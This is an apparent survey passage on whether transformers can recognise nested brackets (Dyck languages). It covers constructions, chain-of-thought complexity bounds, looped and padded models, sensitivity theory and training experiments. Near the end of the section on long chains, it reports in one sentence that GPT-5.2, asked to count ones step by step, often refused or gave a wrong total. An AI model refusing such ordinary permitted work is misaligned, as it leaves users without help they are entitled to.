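The fourth layer then accepts the string. In `([)]`, the first layer compares the two middle brackets and gives both an error bit because their types differ. A string that nests deeper than D still has unmatched brackets after D layers, and the last layer rejects it.

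The number of layers is D + 1 and does not depend on the length. A million symbols nested three deep need the same four layers as the eight symbols above. Encoding one of k bracket types takes about log₂ k numbers and the other information takes four, so the vectors need about 7 entries for 8 types and 11 for 128. The result is consistent with Hahn's theorem, since any fixed number of layers handles nesting only up to a fixed depth.

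The fractions i/n need precision that grows with n. Yao and colleagues prove that a hard-attention network of this kind cannot recognise even nesting of depth 2 if its precision grows more slowly than log n, roughly because it can't give n positions different numbers. *Masked Hard-Attention Transformers Recognize Exactly the Star-Free Languages* (2023) avoids the fractions by writing the same cancelling method in B-RASP, a small programming language whose attention operation selects the nearest suitable position directly.

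The construction does not apply directly to a chatbot, because the right-hand head attends to later symbols, which a language model cannot access as it generates text.

### Matching by depth in two layers

Yao and colleagues' second construction attends only to earlier positions and predicts the next symbol. It relies on the fact that the innermost open bracket is always the latest opening bracket whose depth equals the current depth, because any bracket opened while it remains open must be deeper.

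The first layer averages +1 for each opening bracket and −1 for each closing one, which gives d/i at position i, where d is the depth. The second layer cannot use this value directly, because the same depth gives different values at different positions. The first layer's feed-forward network forms the pair (D + 2 − d)/i and d/i, where D is the maximum depth, and layer normalisation rescales the pair to a fixed length. This removes the division by i and leaves a vector whose angle depends only on the depth. For D = 3, depths 0 to 3 have angles of about 0°, 14°, 34° and 56°.

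The second layer compares the arrows. Position i gives an earlier position j the score

20D² × (arrow at i · arrow at j) + j/n + 2 × (1 if j holds an opening bracket, otherwise 0).

The dot product of two arrows is 1 when their depths are equal and smaller otherwise. The first term therefore selects positions at the right depth, the last term ranks opening brackets above closing ones at that depth, and j/n breaks ties in favour of the latest position. The table shows the scores after the first four symbols of `([()[]])`, with D = 3 and n = 8.

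| Position j | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol | `(` | `[` | `(` | `)` |
| Depth | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Score from position 4 | 171.6 | 182.3 | 168.5 | 180.5 |

The model selects the square bracket at position 2, so the only closing bracket it may write next is `]`. It may also open a new bracket, since the depth is still below 3.

Two layers are enough for any D, and the width again grows only with log k. Recognising finished strings takes a third layer. A recurrent network with fixed precision needs memory proportional to D log k because it has to carry the whole stack from one symbol to the next. The transformer can look back at earlier brackets instead, but it needs precision of order log n, and its running time grows with the square of the string's length, while a recurrent network's grows linearly.

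Yao and colleagues treat the matching head in the second layer as hard attention, but ordinary softmax would spread some of its weight over other positions. With the scores in the table, softmax gives the right bracket about 85% of the weight. In a run of 1,000 symbols such as `()()()`, the last two opening brackets differ in score by only 0.002, so softmax would weight them almost equally. For their first construction, Yao and colleagues note that multiplying the scores by a factor that grows at least as fast as n log(nD) lets softmax imitate hard attention. Hahn's dilution argument doesn't cover scores that grow with the length of the input.

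The rescaling step has the same weakness as Chiang and Cholak's parity model, because real layer normalisation includes a small constant ε. The pair of numbers shrinks as 1/i, so ε eventually outweighs it as the string gets longer, and the arrows lose their fixed length. Larger weights only delay this.

### Removing the depth limit

Matching by depth does not, in principle, require a limit on depth. In *Thinking Like Transformers*, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2021) reported the first demonstration that transformers can recognise all of Dyck-k for every k. They used RASP, the programming language from which C-RASP was derived. A RASP program can mark every pair of positions whose values satisfy a comparison, then average other values over the marked positions.

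Their simpler example program recognises Shuffle-Dyck, which balances each bracket type separately, and compiles to two layers with three heads. Recognising full Dyck-2 requires comparing the depths at two positions, which RASP allows but C-RASP does not. RASP also provides exact positions and the input length, and it does not account for how many bits a real transformer would need for the comparisons.

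Yao and colleagues' version without a depth limit replaces D with the length n in the formula for the angles, so the model needs n as an input along with i/n and i/n³. The arrows for up to n depths then have to fit in the same quarter-circle. At 1,000 symbols, the dot product of the arrows for depths 0 and 1 is about 0.9999995, which the 16-bit formats common in practice would round to 1. With D = 3, it is 0.97 at any length, so a depth limit keeps neighbouring depths distinguishable however long the text is.

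Hayakawa and Sato (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Hierarchical Language Recognition and Generation by Transformers*, dispensed with position vectors altogether. Their model needs only a start token and attention restricted to earlier positions. In an even average, the start token's share falls from 1/2 to 1/3 to 1/4 as the string grows, so each position can work out where it is. Their recogniser has five layers:

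1. The first computes positions from the start token.
2. The second and third compute the depth and the depth plus one. Both are necessary because the depth after a closing bracket is one lower than the depth after its partner.
3. The fourth directs each closing bracket to the latest opening bracket at the matching depth and compares their types.
4. The fifth checks that every comparison succeeded and that the final depth is zero.

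Predicting the next symbol takes three layers. For this task, Hayakawa and Sato use a stricter standard than Yao and colleagues, requiring the model's probabilities to come as close as desired to the true ones. But they assume infinite precision, and say it is unclear whether all the operations could be done in floating-point arithmetic. An earlier two-layer construction by Wen and colleagues also works without position vectors, but only up to a fixed depth, and its width grows as k²D². With k = 8 types and depth D = 10, k²D² is 6,400.

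The constructions for k bracket types compare as follows. In all of them the width grows with log k.

| Construction | Depth | Layers to recognise | Layers to predict the next symbol | Position information | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yao and colleagues, cancelling pairs | up to D | D + 1 | D | i/n for recognition; also i and n for prediction | grows as log n |
| Yao and colleagues, matching by depth | up to D | 3 | 2 | i/n | grows as log n |
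| Yao and colleagues, no depth limit | any | not given | 2 | i/n, i/n³ and n | grows as log n |
| Hayakawa and Sato | any | 5 | 3 | start token only | unlimited |

### From suitable weights to trained models

Each construction proves that, under its own assumptions, a transformer with suitable weights can handle nesting of limited depth. It doesn't establish whether training finds such weights, or whether a model trained on ordinary text would use them for brackets in a source file.

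Yao and colleagues trained small transformers on bounded Dyck languages. For the language with 8 bracket types and depth up to 10, they trained on strings of up to 700 symbols and tested on strings of 701 to 1,400. Models with at least two layers were nearly perfect at the training lengths with any of the three position encodings tested. On the longer strings, only models that received each symbol's position as a single number proportional to its place in the string stayed nearly perfect. The two standard methods, learned position vectors and vectors built from sines and cosines, failed on these strings because training had never covered the later positions.

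They then trained two-layer models with the single-number encoding on 16 languages, with 2 to 128 bracket types and depths of 3 to 15. Accuracy exceeded 99.9% at the training lengths and 94% on longer strings in every language. A recurrent network of similar width fell below 80% on the three languages that combined many types with great depth.

These figures are averages over closing brackets, but a file needs every bracket to be right. If a model gets 99.9% of closing brackets right and its errors are independent, it has about a 70% chance of making no mistakes in a string with 350 of them.

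Hayakawa and Sato found a similar effect of position encoding when they trained models on 8 bracket types without a depth limit. Models with position vectors were more accurate up to the training length of 700 symbols, but their accuracy dropped significantly on strings of 701 to 840 symbols. The accuracy of models without position vectors dropped only slightly on those longer strings.

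## Whether writing out steps removes the limit

The theorems so far concern a single pass, but most current chatbots can write a chain of thought before they answer. Each token they write joins the input, and all the layers run again to produce the next one. A model with 4 layers that writes 1,000 tokens can therefore run up to 4,000 layers in succession instead of 4. One view is that this makes the single-pass limits irrelevant to models that reason in text. Another is that these models are still limited, because they need a minimum number of steps and make errors in chains longer than those they were trained on.

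### Keeping a stack on the page

A model can use its own text as a stack. Take the string `([][)]`, which passes a separate count for each bracket type but is wrong. After each symbol, the model writes down the brackets that are still open:

| Symbol read | `(` | `[` | `]` | `[` | `)` |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line written | `(` | `( [` | `(` | `( [` | error |

The fifth symbol does not match the last bracket on the previous line. Each line depends only on the line before it and the next symbol, however long the string is.

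Copying the whole stack at every step takes many tokens when the nesting is deep. The model could instead record only the changes, such as "add `[`" or "remove `[`". It could then find the top bracket as Yao and colleagues' two-layer construction does, by looking for the latest one opened at the current depth. Kolaitis and Sengupta describe the same method for simulating a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which reads and writes symbols on a tape. The transformer adds up the machine's past movements to find the machine's current position on the tape, looks for the last step at which the machine was there, and reads the symbol the machine wrote at that step.

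Dyck-2 lies inside TC0, so a single pass may be enough for it. Written steps matter more for evaluating Boolean formulas, which a single pass cannot do at every length if TC0 and NC1 differ. For ((1 ∧ 0) ∨ ¬(0 ∨ 0)), a model could write:

1. (0 ∨ ¬(0 ∨ 0))
2. (0 ∨ ¬0)
3. (0 ∨ 1)
4. 1

Each line replaces one innermost part with its value and copies the rest.

### Erasing the steps

He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, tested whether the content of the written text is what helps. Their main task is equivalent to tracking a regular icosahedron, a solid with 20 faces, through a series of rotations. The model must name the final orientation out of 60 possibilities. Like formula evaluation, this is among the hardest problems in NC1. If TC0 and NC1 differ, no fixed number of passes can do better than guessing on long random inputs, and a guess is right 1.67% of the time.

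Four-layer transformers that wrote down the orientation after every rotation always answered correctly at every length tested up to 128 rotations. When He and colleagues replaced this text with filler, random tokens or a template before the model answered, accuracy fell to between 1.48% and 1.88%. The models still depended on the text after reinforcement learning that rewarded only the final answer.

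Models that wrote out no steps could follow only the start of a long input. With 2 layers they tracked about 8 rotations, with 4 layers about 30, and with 8 layers about 110. Models that wrote down only some of the orientations did no better than guessing. Since 4 layers can follow about 30 rotations in one pass, this failure probably comes from training rather than too few layers.

Larger models also depend on the text they write. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, replacing that text with filler lowered the accuracy of four open-weight reasoning models by 52 to 60 percentage points.

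### From number of steps to problem class

The power of a chain of thought depends on how its length grows with the input length n. Kolaitis and Sengupta collect the main results:

| Steps written | Precision | Attention | Problems the model can solve |
|---|---|---|---|
| grows as log n | fixed | softmax | only problems in AC0 |
| grows as log n | grows as log n | softmax | only problems in TC0 |
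| grows as n | grows as log n | averaging hard attention | all those solvable in linear time, none that need more than quadratic time |
| polynomial in n | grows as log n | averaging hard attention | exactly those solvable in polynomial time |
| unlimited | grows as log n | softmax | all those a Turing machine can solve |

A logarithmic number of steps leaves the model within the same complexity classes as a single pass. A linear number is enough for Dyck-2 and for most programming languages, whose parsers run in linear time. *Reasoning About Reasoning* (Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues, 2026) cites a proof by William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal that a linear number is not enough for some context-free languages, given a conjecture about how fast context-free parsing can be.

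For a file of n = 10,000 tokens, log n is about 13 and n² is 100 million. Kolaitis and Sengupta give 256,000 tokens as an example of a real model's context window, the most text it can take in at once, so a chain of length n² would not fit.

### Loops and blank tokens

Transformers can also gain computation without visible text. A looped transformer runs the same block of layers several times before it produces a token, which adds successive steps. A padded transformer has blank tokens after its input, which add room for parallel work but no successive steps.

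*Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (Svete, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) shows what each method adds. With a polynomial number of blank tokens and no loops, transformers compute exactly AC0 at fixed precision and exactly TC0 at logarithmic precision. Blank tokens therefore let a transformer compute everything in its class but nothing outside it. If the number of loops grows as log n, the depth of the matching circuits grows at the same rate. At logarithmic precision, those circuits can evaluate Boolean formulas.

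*Context-free Recognition with Transformers* (Jerad, Svete and colleagues, 2026) proves that loops and blank tokens together are enough for transformers to recognize every context-free language. The method works on the parse tree, which shows how a grammar builds a string. Any tree has a node whose removal leaves pieces no more than half its size. Splitting repeatedly at such nodes takes a number of rounds proportional to log N, where N is the length of the string.

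The right split is not known in advance, so the transformer tries every option in parallel, using the blank tokens as workspace. Cutting a piece out of the middle leaves a stretch of text with a gap. There are about N⁴ ways to place the two ends of the stretch and the two ends of the gap, and each has about N² further splits to try, so the method needs about N⁶ blank tokens.

Two restrictions on the grammar reduce this number. An unambiguous grammar gives each string at most one parse tree. In a linear grammar, each rule leaves at most one part to expand. The last column ignores constant factors.

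| Grammar | Loops | Blank tokens | Blank tokens for 100 symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any context-free | log N | N⁶ | 1 trillion |
| Unambiguous | log² N | N³ | 1 million |
| Unambiguous and linear | log N | N² | 10,000 |

These figures assume that some heads can attend to later tokens in the string. If all heads attend only to earlier tokens, as in a language model, Jerad and colleagues' bounds on blank tokens rise by a factor of N.

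A transformer can evaluate Boolean formulas without blank tokens if each operator comes after its two inputs, so that 1 ∨ 0 becomes 1 0 ∨. It can then store each operator's result at that operator's position. In every loop, it computes the results of all operators whose inputs are already known. A standard shortcut keeps the number of loops proportional to log N, even for lopsided formulas.

Jerad and colleagues then trained small models, increasing the number of blank tokens only in proportion to N. The table gives the best percentage accuracy over five runs.

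| Language | Fixed depth | With loops | With loops and blank tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dyck-1 | 85 | 86 | 86 |
| Dyck-2 | 83 | 84 | 87 |
| Palindromes | 68 | 67 | 72 |
| Boolean formulas, operator between inputs | 80 | 78 | 81 |
| Boolean formulas, operator after inputs | 67 | 75 | 75 |

The largest gain, 8 points, is on the form of Boolean formula that the theory covers. The 4-point gain on Dyck-2 is weaker evidence, since it comes from comparing only the best of five runs. No model came close to perfect even on Dyck-1, which a transformer of fixed depth can express, so extra depth did not solve the training problem.

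Loops also make the amount a model writes a weaker guide to how much it computes. Zhou and Lu built a transformer in which L loops per token reduce the number of written tokens by a factor of L (*Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers*, 2026). With 10 loops, a chain of 1,000 tokens shrinks to 100, and the steps in between are not written out. The construction assumes that the model's memory already holds the input in a suitable form, and Zhou and Lu offer only conjectures about what it means for real models.

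### Tasks that need long chains

Some tasks need long chains of thought whatever method the model uses. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (Amiri, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proves that when a hard-attention transformer computes parity, its chain of thought must grow at least in proportion to the length of the input.

The proof extends Hahn's argument, in which an adversary fixes part of the input so that each value inside the model depends on only a few of the remaining symbols. The adversary can then determine each written token by fixing a bounded number of further symbols. If the chain of written tokens is much shorter than the input, some symbols remain free after every written token is determined. Changing one of these symbols changes the parity without changing the model's answer.

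Amiri and colleagues also found that, under hard attention, each language that a machine with finite memory can recognise needs either no written steps or a number at least proportional to the input length. Bounded Dyck languages need none, but parity needs at least that many. Blank tokens are a poor substitute for written steps, since the number parity would require grows faster than any polynomial in the input length.

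Tomlinson and colleagues used a different idealised model, which limits how much information can cross any dividing line in the input. The part after the line receives a fixed-size summary of the part before it and can look up a fixed number of earlier tokens. They proved that, under this limit, a model must write a number of tokens at least linear in the input's length to solve majority, to find two numbers in a list that sum with the last one to a multiple of m, or to decide whether a path connects two points in a network.

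The two idealised models give different results for parity. Parity is easy in Tomlinson and colleagues' model, because one bit can carry the parity of everything before the line. Softmax attention at logarithmic precision can compute both parity and majority with no written steps, so neither lower bound applies to it directly. Amiri and colleagues leave open whether a more realistic model of attention would allow shorter chains that models can still learn through training.

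Tests on commercial models fit the linear bounds. Tomlinson and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both since superseded, inputs of size 5 to 101. With reasoning off, GPT-5.2's accuracy fell to chance as the inputs grew. With reasoning on, it was nearly perfect on all three tasks, and its token use rose roughly in proportion to input size. Gemini 2.5 Pro used 8,000 to 9,000 tokens at size 101 on majority and on the number-matching task, but its accuracy on majority fell to about 75%.

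### Why written steps may fail on longer inputs

A chain of thought that works on short inputs may break down on long ones. Under an idealised account of training, transformers stay correct on longer inputs when a C-RASP program can express the task. *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (2025) extended C-RASP to include written steps and showed that softmax transformers can recognise any language the extended programs accept.

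Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026), in *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)*, proved that such programs solve only problems in TC0 if they use a fixed set of symbols and standard position encodings. A chain that takes a transformer beyond TC0 therefore lacks this guarantee. The theorem doesn't show how soon such a chain will fail.

Kraus and colleagues identify two operations that transformers struggle to extend to greater lengths, and each way of writing out a stack requires one of them. A model that rewrites its whole stack at every step has to copy long strings, while one that records only changes has to find the latest of several entries for the same item.

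Their solution gives each storage place its own label, called a signpost token, so the model can refer to a place without copying its surroundings. It also records both the old and the new value in each log entry. Suppose the second place in a stack changes from empty to `[`, from `[` to empty, and from empty to `(`. The log contains one change to `[` and one away from it, so no square bracket remains. It contains one change to `(` and none away from it, so the place now holds a round bracket. The model can therefore work out the current value by comparing counts, without having to find the latest entry.

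Kraus and colleagues proved that transformers with an unlimited supply of labels can learn to simulate any Turing machine in a way that extends to inputs longer than those in training. The chain of thought grows in proportion to the machine's running time plus the length of the input. The proof again assumes idealised training. A real model has a limited context window, so a finite set of labels would be enough, but training still has to prepare the model for labels and positions that don't appear in short examples.

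A suitable chain is enough to solve parity without labels. For 1101, the model writes "even, odd, even, odd". It stops after writing one more word than the input has ones, and the last word is the answer. Transformers with 25 million parameters, trained on strings of up to 30 bits, stayed accurate up to 60 bits with this chain but not with a standard one. Labels improved results on Boolean formulas longer than those in training. On a task that tracks the order of five objects, combining labels with change logs worked best.

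The format also matters for larger models. Kraus and colleagues prompted three open-weight models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, giving each five worked examples. Numbered labels generally improved accuracy on formulas and on the ordering task, and the gains grew with input length.

### The cost of a long chain

A model can make a mistake at every step it writes. If errors are independent and the model never corrects them, a chain of 10,000 steps is right 99% of the time only if the error rate per step is about one in a million.

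Errors can add up quickly even when a model writes out its steps. He et al. tested Qwen3-32B, an open-weight reasoning model, on the rotation task. They described the task in words and listed the result of each rotation from every starting orientation, so each step was a table lookup. With its full chain of thought, the model was right 62% of the time after 4 rotations and 29% after 8, as expected if each lookup succeeded 86% to 89% of the time. Beyond 8 rotations, accuracy never exceeded 7.5%. Theorems about a single pass don't explain this decline, because the model could write down every step.

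A complete record makes mistakes easier to find. He and colleagues point out that when each line follows from the previous line and the next input symbol, a single pass can check all the lines in parallel, even on a task that a single pass could not solve. This check does not work if the model skips the hard steps or writes only its conclusion.

Long chains also use up the output budget. For a file of 10,000 brackets with an average depth of 5, writing out the full stack after each bracket takes at least 50,000 tokens. Doubling the text also roughly quadruples the computation for attention. If the number of steps a task needs grows in proportion to the input, any fixed budget will eventually be too small. When Tomlinson and colleagues turned off GPT-5.2's internal reasoning and limited its written steps to 50 or 100 words, its accuracy on the matching and path tasks fell as the inputs grew.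 With 200 words, it was nearly perfect even at size 101.

Models also don't always write the steps they need. When Tomlinson and colleagues told GPT-5.2 to count ones step by step with its internal reasoning off, it often refused or gave a wrong total without writing the steps.

With enough written steps, a transformer can in principle solve any nesting task that a conventional program can solve in polynomial time. Success on tasks that are impossible in a single pass then depends on how many tokens the model can generate and how reliably it carries out each step. If it answers immediately or leaves out the hard steps, the single-pass limits apply again.

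## The case that training, more than architecture, sets the limit

Parity is the standard example of a task that transformers can express but struggle to learn. On one view, most observed failures are also failures to learn something the architecture can express. If so, theorems about expressivity explain few of the errors that users see, and predicting those errors requires a theory of what transformers learn in training.

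### How much an answer depends on each symbol

In *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, Hahn and Rofin (2024) attribute transformers' difficulty with parity to its sensitivity. The sensitivity of a yes-or-no task at a given string is the number of bits that would each change the answer if flipped alone. The average sensitivity at length n is the mean of this number over all 2^n strings.

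Flipping any bit of an n-bit string changes its parity, so the average sensitivity of parity is n. For majority on three bits, the strings 000 and 111 have sensitivity 0, because no single flip changes the majority. The other six strings have sensitivity 2. In 110, flipping either 1 changes the majority, but flipping the 0 does not. The average is 12/8, or 1.5. In longer strings of odd length, flipping a bit changes the majority only when the other bits split evenly, and the average sensitivity is about 0.8√n.

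| Length | Parity | Majority | Value of the first bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 101 | 101 | about 8 | 1 |
| 1,001 | 1,001 | about 25 | 1 |

### Why training rarely finds sensitive functions

Training changes a model's weights in small steps to reduce the loss, a measure of its error. A minimum, a setting of the weights where the loss is lowest, is flat if nearby settings work almost as well and sharp if a small change in the weights greatly increases the loss. Hahn and Rofin proved that any transformer computing a highly sensitive function on long inputs is at a sharp minimum.

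Because of dilution, a parity model has to magnify tiny differences, either with large weights or with layer normalisation. Hahn and Rofin's bound covers both:

C × (average squared magnification) ≥ S / √(n log n) − H/n,

where S is the average sensitivity, H is the number of heads and C grows with the size of the weights. For parity, the right-hand side grows roughly as √(n / log n). Going from 100 bits to 10,000 raises it about sevenfold. For majority it does not grow at all.

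The magnification from layer normalisation is fragile because it comes from dividing by a very small number. If a slight change in the weights moves the variance from 0.0001 to 0.0004, the magnification halves. To measure this sensitivity, Hahn and Rofin code the two answers as −1 and +1, shift all the weights by a small random amount and take the average squared change in the output. In a parity model that is wide relative to its depth, this change approaches 1 on long inputs, which is as large as if the shifted model output 0, halfway between the answers, for every string. With a smaller shift, the model still breaks down, but on longer inputs. Their theorem gives no such lower bound for majority.

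So only a tiny part of the space of possible weights computes parity on long strings, and a model must reach the minimum exactly to stay correct at every length. If it only comes close, it may work on the training strings but fail on longer ones.

In experiments on strings of 4 to 30 bits, sharpness rose steadily with length for parity. For majority and for reading the first bit, it was orders of magnitude lower and barely rose. When models learned parity on 25 bits, their sharpness jumped just as the loss fell to zero. Hahn and Rofin also trained models on some of the 1,024 strings of ten bits, labelled by a random function, and had them label the rest. The resulting function was less sensitive than the true one, especially when the models had fewer examples.

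The same account explains why writing out "even, odd, even, odd" helps. Each word depends only on the previous word and one new bit, so no step is very sensitive. Models that wrote these steps had low sharpness even at lengths around 300.

The theorem applies only to very long inputs and to models in which every position can attend to later ones. It describes the shape of the loss, not the path training takes. It also doesn't clearly separate training from architecture. Recurrent networks learn parity easily, so the transformer's design creates the difficulty, even though it shows up in training.

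### An idealised learner

Sensitivity applies to functions defined on all strings of bits, so it doesn't cover brackets. *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) gives a broader account that does. It replaces real training with an idealised learner. For each context length n, the learner sees the correct output for every input up to length n/2. Among the transformers that reproduce all these outputs, it picks one that is as simple as possible, or very nearly so. The complexity measure adds up the number of layers and heads, the bits of precision, the size of the weights and the amount of attention that depends only on the distance between positions.

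If a C-RASP program solves the task, then for every n beyond some length N₀, a learner trained on inputs up to length n/2 picks only transformers that are correct on all inputs up to length n. In the proof, the program compiles into transformers whose complexity stays below a fixed bound however long the input is, and only finitely many algorithms fall below that bound. Each wrong algorithm makes an error on some input, and the learner discards it once n/2 reaches that input's length, so eventually only correct algorithms remain.

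Majority and Dyck-1 have C-RASP programs, so the account predicts success on longer inputs, even without position vectors. Parity has no such program, and neither does Dyck-2 without a depth limit. Huang and colleagues give a short proof for Dyck-2, using a string of N opening brackets followed by N closing ones, cut in the middle. For transformers of the kind that C-RASP compiles into, C log N bits about the first half are enough to finish the computation from the second half, where C is fixed for each model. But there are 2^N possible sequences of opening brackets, each with a different correct ending, so N bits are necessary, which is more than C log N when N is large enough. Dyck-2 with a depth limit does have a program, so the account predicts success there too.

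The theorem guarantees generalisation only for tasks that have a program. On a task without one, the idealised learner may still generalise from length n/2 to n, but it must fail if test lengths grow fast enough relative to training lengths. The theorem also doesn't give the size of N₀, and Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues later proved that no algorithm can compute such a threshold in general.

Training results matched the predictions well. Huang and colleagues trained transformers on strings of up to 50 symbols and tested them on strings of 101 to 150. Of 17 regular languages, 13 have programs in a version of C-RASP that can also use some information about position. The models generalised on those 13 and failed on the other four, which have no such program. One of the four seems trivial. It contains the strings of a, b and e in which the last symbol other than e is b, and a machine can recognise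 it by remembering one symbol. The results slightly overstate the match, because Huang and colleagues chose the training settings partly by how well models did on strings of up to 100 symbols.

### Seven theories and nineteen tasks

The broadest test of such predictions was *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (October 2026). Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson used seven theories to label 19 tasks "easy" or "hard" for a transformer in a single pass, proving new results where the literature had gaps. They then compared the labels with the results of three experiments.

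Five of the theories have already appeared: star-free languages, AC0, TC0, C-RASP and sensitivity. Another, BAPO, limits how much information crosses any dividing line in the input, and is the idealised model behind Tomlinson and colleagues' bounds on chains of thought. The last, massively parallel computation (MPC), treats positions as machines with small memories that exchange messages over a fixed number of rounds.

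The tasks include majority, parity, binary addition, Dyck-1 and Dyck-2 with and without a depth limit, and finding paths in a network. Others are lookup tasks. In "index", the model reports the symbol at a given position. In "k-hop induction", it finds the most recent earlier occurrence of the current symbol, moves to the symbol after it, and repeats this k times.

The experiments measured different kinds of success:

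- **Learning at a fixed size.** Altabaa and colleagues trained four-layer transformers from scratch on inputs of one size, from 8 to 256, and tested them on new inputs of the same size. They used between 256 and 65,536 training examples and five random starts, or seeds.
- **Generalising to longer inputs.** They trained models on sizes 8 to 32 and tested them on sizes up to 256. They tried 27 configurations, combining three model sizes with nine ways of encoding position, again with five seeds each.
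- **Pretrained language models.** They gave GPT-5, GPT-5.4 mini, GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all older than today's leading models, inputs of size 8 to 128. Reasoning was off, and each prompt contained three solved examples.

A task counted as easy if at least one model reached 90% at the largest size. The best constant answer scores 0% and perfect accuracy scores 100%, except on bracket tasks, where the score is the share of strings in which the model got every position right.

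The table shows how many labels matched the results. Sensitivity applies only to some tasks. The last row gives the baseline score from calling every task hard.

| Theory | Fixed size (19 tasks) | Longer inputs (16 tasks) | Pretrained models (17 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star-free | 15 | 10 | 11 |
| AC0 | 12 | 8 | 8 |
| TC0 | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| C-RASP | 16 | 13 | 12 |
| MPC | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| BAPO | 12 | 8 | 8 |
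| Sensitivity | 6 of 9 | 5 of 6 | 2 of 7 |
| "Hard" every time | 11 | 10 | 15 |

Of the theories that cover every task, C-RASP did best in all three experiments. Its lead on longer inputs is the most informative, because Huang and colleagues' theorem is about longer inputs. But no theory beat the yardstick on pretrained models.

The wrong predictions point to what each theory leaves out. BAPO and the theories that assume hard attention predict that majority is hard, but small models learned it and generalised to longer inputs. C-RASP predicts that one-hop induction is hard, because its programs can count but cannot look up a symbol by its content. Small models learned that task too, and five of the 27 configurations generalised to size 256.

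### What the small models did with brackets

For brackets, size means the number of pairs, so a string of size 256 has 512 symbols. After every symbol, the model had to give the exact set of symbols that could legally come next.

| Task | Trained and tested at the same size | Trained on up to 32 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Dyck-1, depth up to 4 | solved at every size, up to 256 pairs | not solved up to 256 pairs |
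| Dyck-2, depth up to 4 | solved at every size, up to 256 pairs | not solved up to 256 pairs |
| Dyck-1, no depth limit | solved only up to 64 pairs | solved up to 256 pairs by one seed in one configuration |
| Dyck-2, no depth limit | solved only up to 64 pairs | not solved up to 256 pairs |

The results at fixed size agree with the constructions for bounded depth. Without a depth limit, strings get deeper as they get longer. A random string of 64 bracket pairs reaches a depth of about 13 on average, and one of 256 pairs reaches about 27.

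Dyck-1 without a depth limit gives some of the best evidence for the training view, because a two-layer transformer can solve it by counting, but training almost never produced a model that solved it. Four-layer models trained on up to 65,536 strings of 128 or 256 pairs got only 20% to 33% of new strings right. That is little better than ignoring the brackets and always giving the same answer, which is correct on the roughly one quarter of such strings that return to depth zero only at the end. One model trained only on strings of up to 32 pairs solved the task at every tested size up to 256. It had a start token and no position vectors, which suits the C-RASP counting program. None of the other 134 runs on this task, counting every configuration and seed, did as well.

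Transformers' failure on Dyck-2 without a depth limit is weaker evidence. It fits the C-RASP claim that no counting program exists for the task, but the same failure would occur if a solution existed and training had not found it.

The results for bounded depth conflict with C-RASP's prediction that both tasks generalise. They do not refute the theorem, because real training differs from the idealised learner and 32 pairs may be far below N₀. But they show that we can infer little about a particular model from the guarantee.

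### Parity and the training data

The five models trained on parity got only 49.7% to 59.1% right on a sample of their own training data, which consisted of 65,536 examples of eight bits each. There are only 256 different eight-bit strings, so memorising 256 answers would have been enough, and theorems about parity at unlimited length cannot explain the failure.

Altabaa and colleagues conclude that the main barrier is learning, and suspect that sensitivity comes closest to the real mechanism. That seems reasonable, though Hahn and Rofin's theorem concerns long inputs and doesn't by itself predict failure at eight bits. Hahn and Rofin also trained some transformers to learn parity on up to 30 bits, using a somewhat different architecture and training set-up. The length at which parity becomes unlearnable therefore depends on details that neither theory covers.

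Altabaa and colleagues ran a cleaner test by keeping the architecture and changing the training. Their task, edge existence, is to determine whether a particular link appears in a list of a network's links. Models trained only on the final answer failed even on small networks. When the training data also labelled each link as a match or not, models solved the task at every size except 128, where the best seed reached 87%. The version with labels also put the question before the list, which may have helped, but it showed that the same kind of model could do the task.

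### Why "hard" was a safer prediction than "easy"

Across all seven theories, 34 of 40 "hard" labels and 47 of 83 "easy" labels matched the results at fixed size. On pretrained models, 38 of 40 "hard" labels and 11 of 69 "easy" labels matched.

Altabaa and colleagues give two reasons why "easy" labels failed. Some rest on weights constructed by hand, which training may never produce. Others rest on loose upper bounds such as TC0, under which 17 of the 19 tasks count as easy.

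"Hard" labels are also easier to get right, because any failure counts as a correct prediction, whatever caused it. Hard-attention theories were right about parity, but the limit they describe is not why the models failed on eight bits. Pretrained models failed 15 of the 17 tasks, so almost any "hard" label would have been right for them.

### Pretrained models and the form of the answer

With reasoning off, the pretrained models succeeded at the largest size only on edge existence and on checking whether all bits, or any bits, are ones. They failed on majority and index, which much smaller transformers had learned from scratch. If the large models share the same basic architecture, as researchers generally believe, something else must explain the difference. Altabaa and colleagues suggest the training data, the training recipe and the way models split text into tokens.

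The language models' bracket scores should be read with more caution. The small models gave one set of legal symbols at each position as they read the string. The language models had to write all the sets afterwards as a structured list, with one entry for the empty string and one after each bracket. A string of 128 pairs requires 257 entries, and one wrong, missing or extra entry makes the whole string count as a failure. A model that gets each entry right 99% of the time, with independent errors, would produce a perfect list only about 8% of the time.

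When Altabaa and colleagues turned reasoning on, GPT-5 solved most tasks up to size 128 but still had trouble with brackets. They think the answer format is the likely cause, so the low scores don't show that GPT-5 would fail to spot an unmatched bracket in a file of the same length.

### Many solutions, one level of accuracy

Training also affects which algorithm a successful model uses. Early experiments suggested that transformers learn to imitate a stack. In *How Can Self-Attention Networks Recognize Dyck-n Languages?*, Ebrahimi, Gelda and Zhang (2020) trained two-layer transformers on strings of up to 50 symbols. On Dyck-2 strings of 102 to 126 symbols, a transformer with a start token got 58.8% right, one without a start token got almost none right, and a recurrent network got up to 73.2%.

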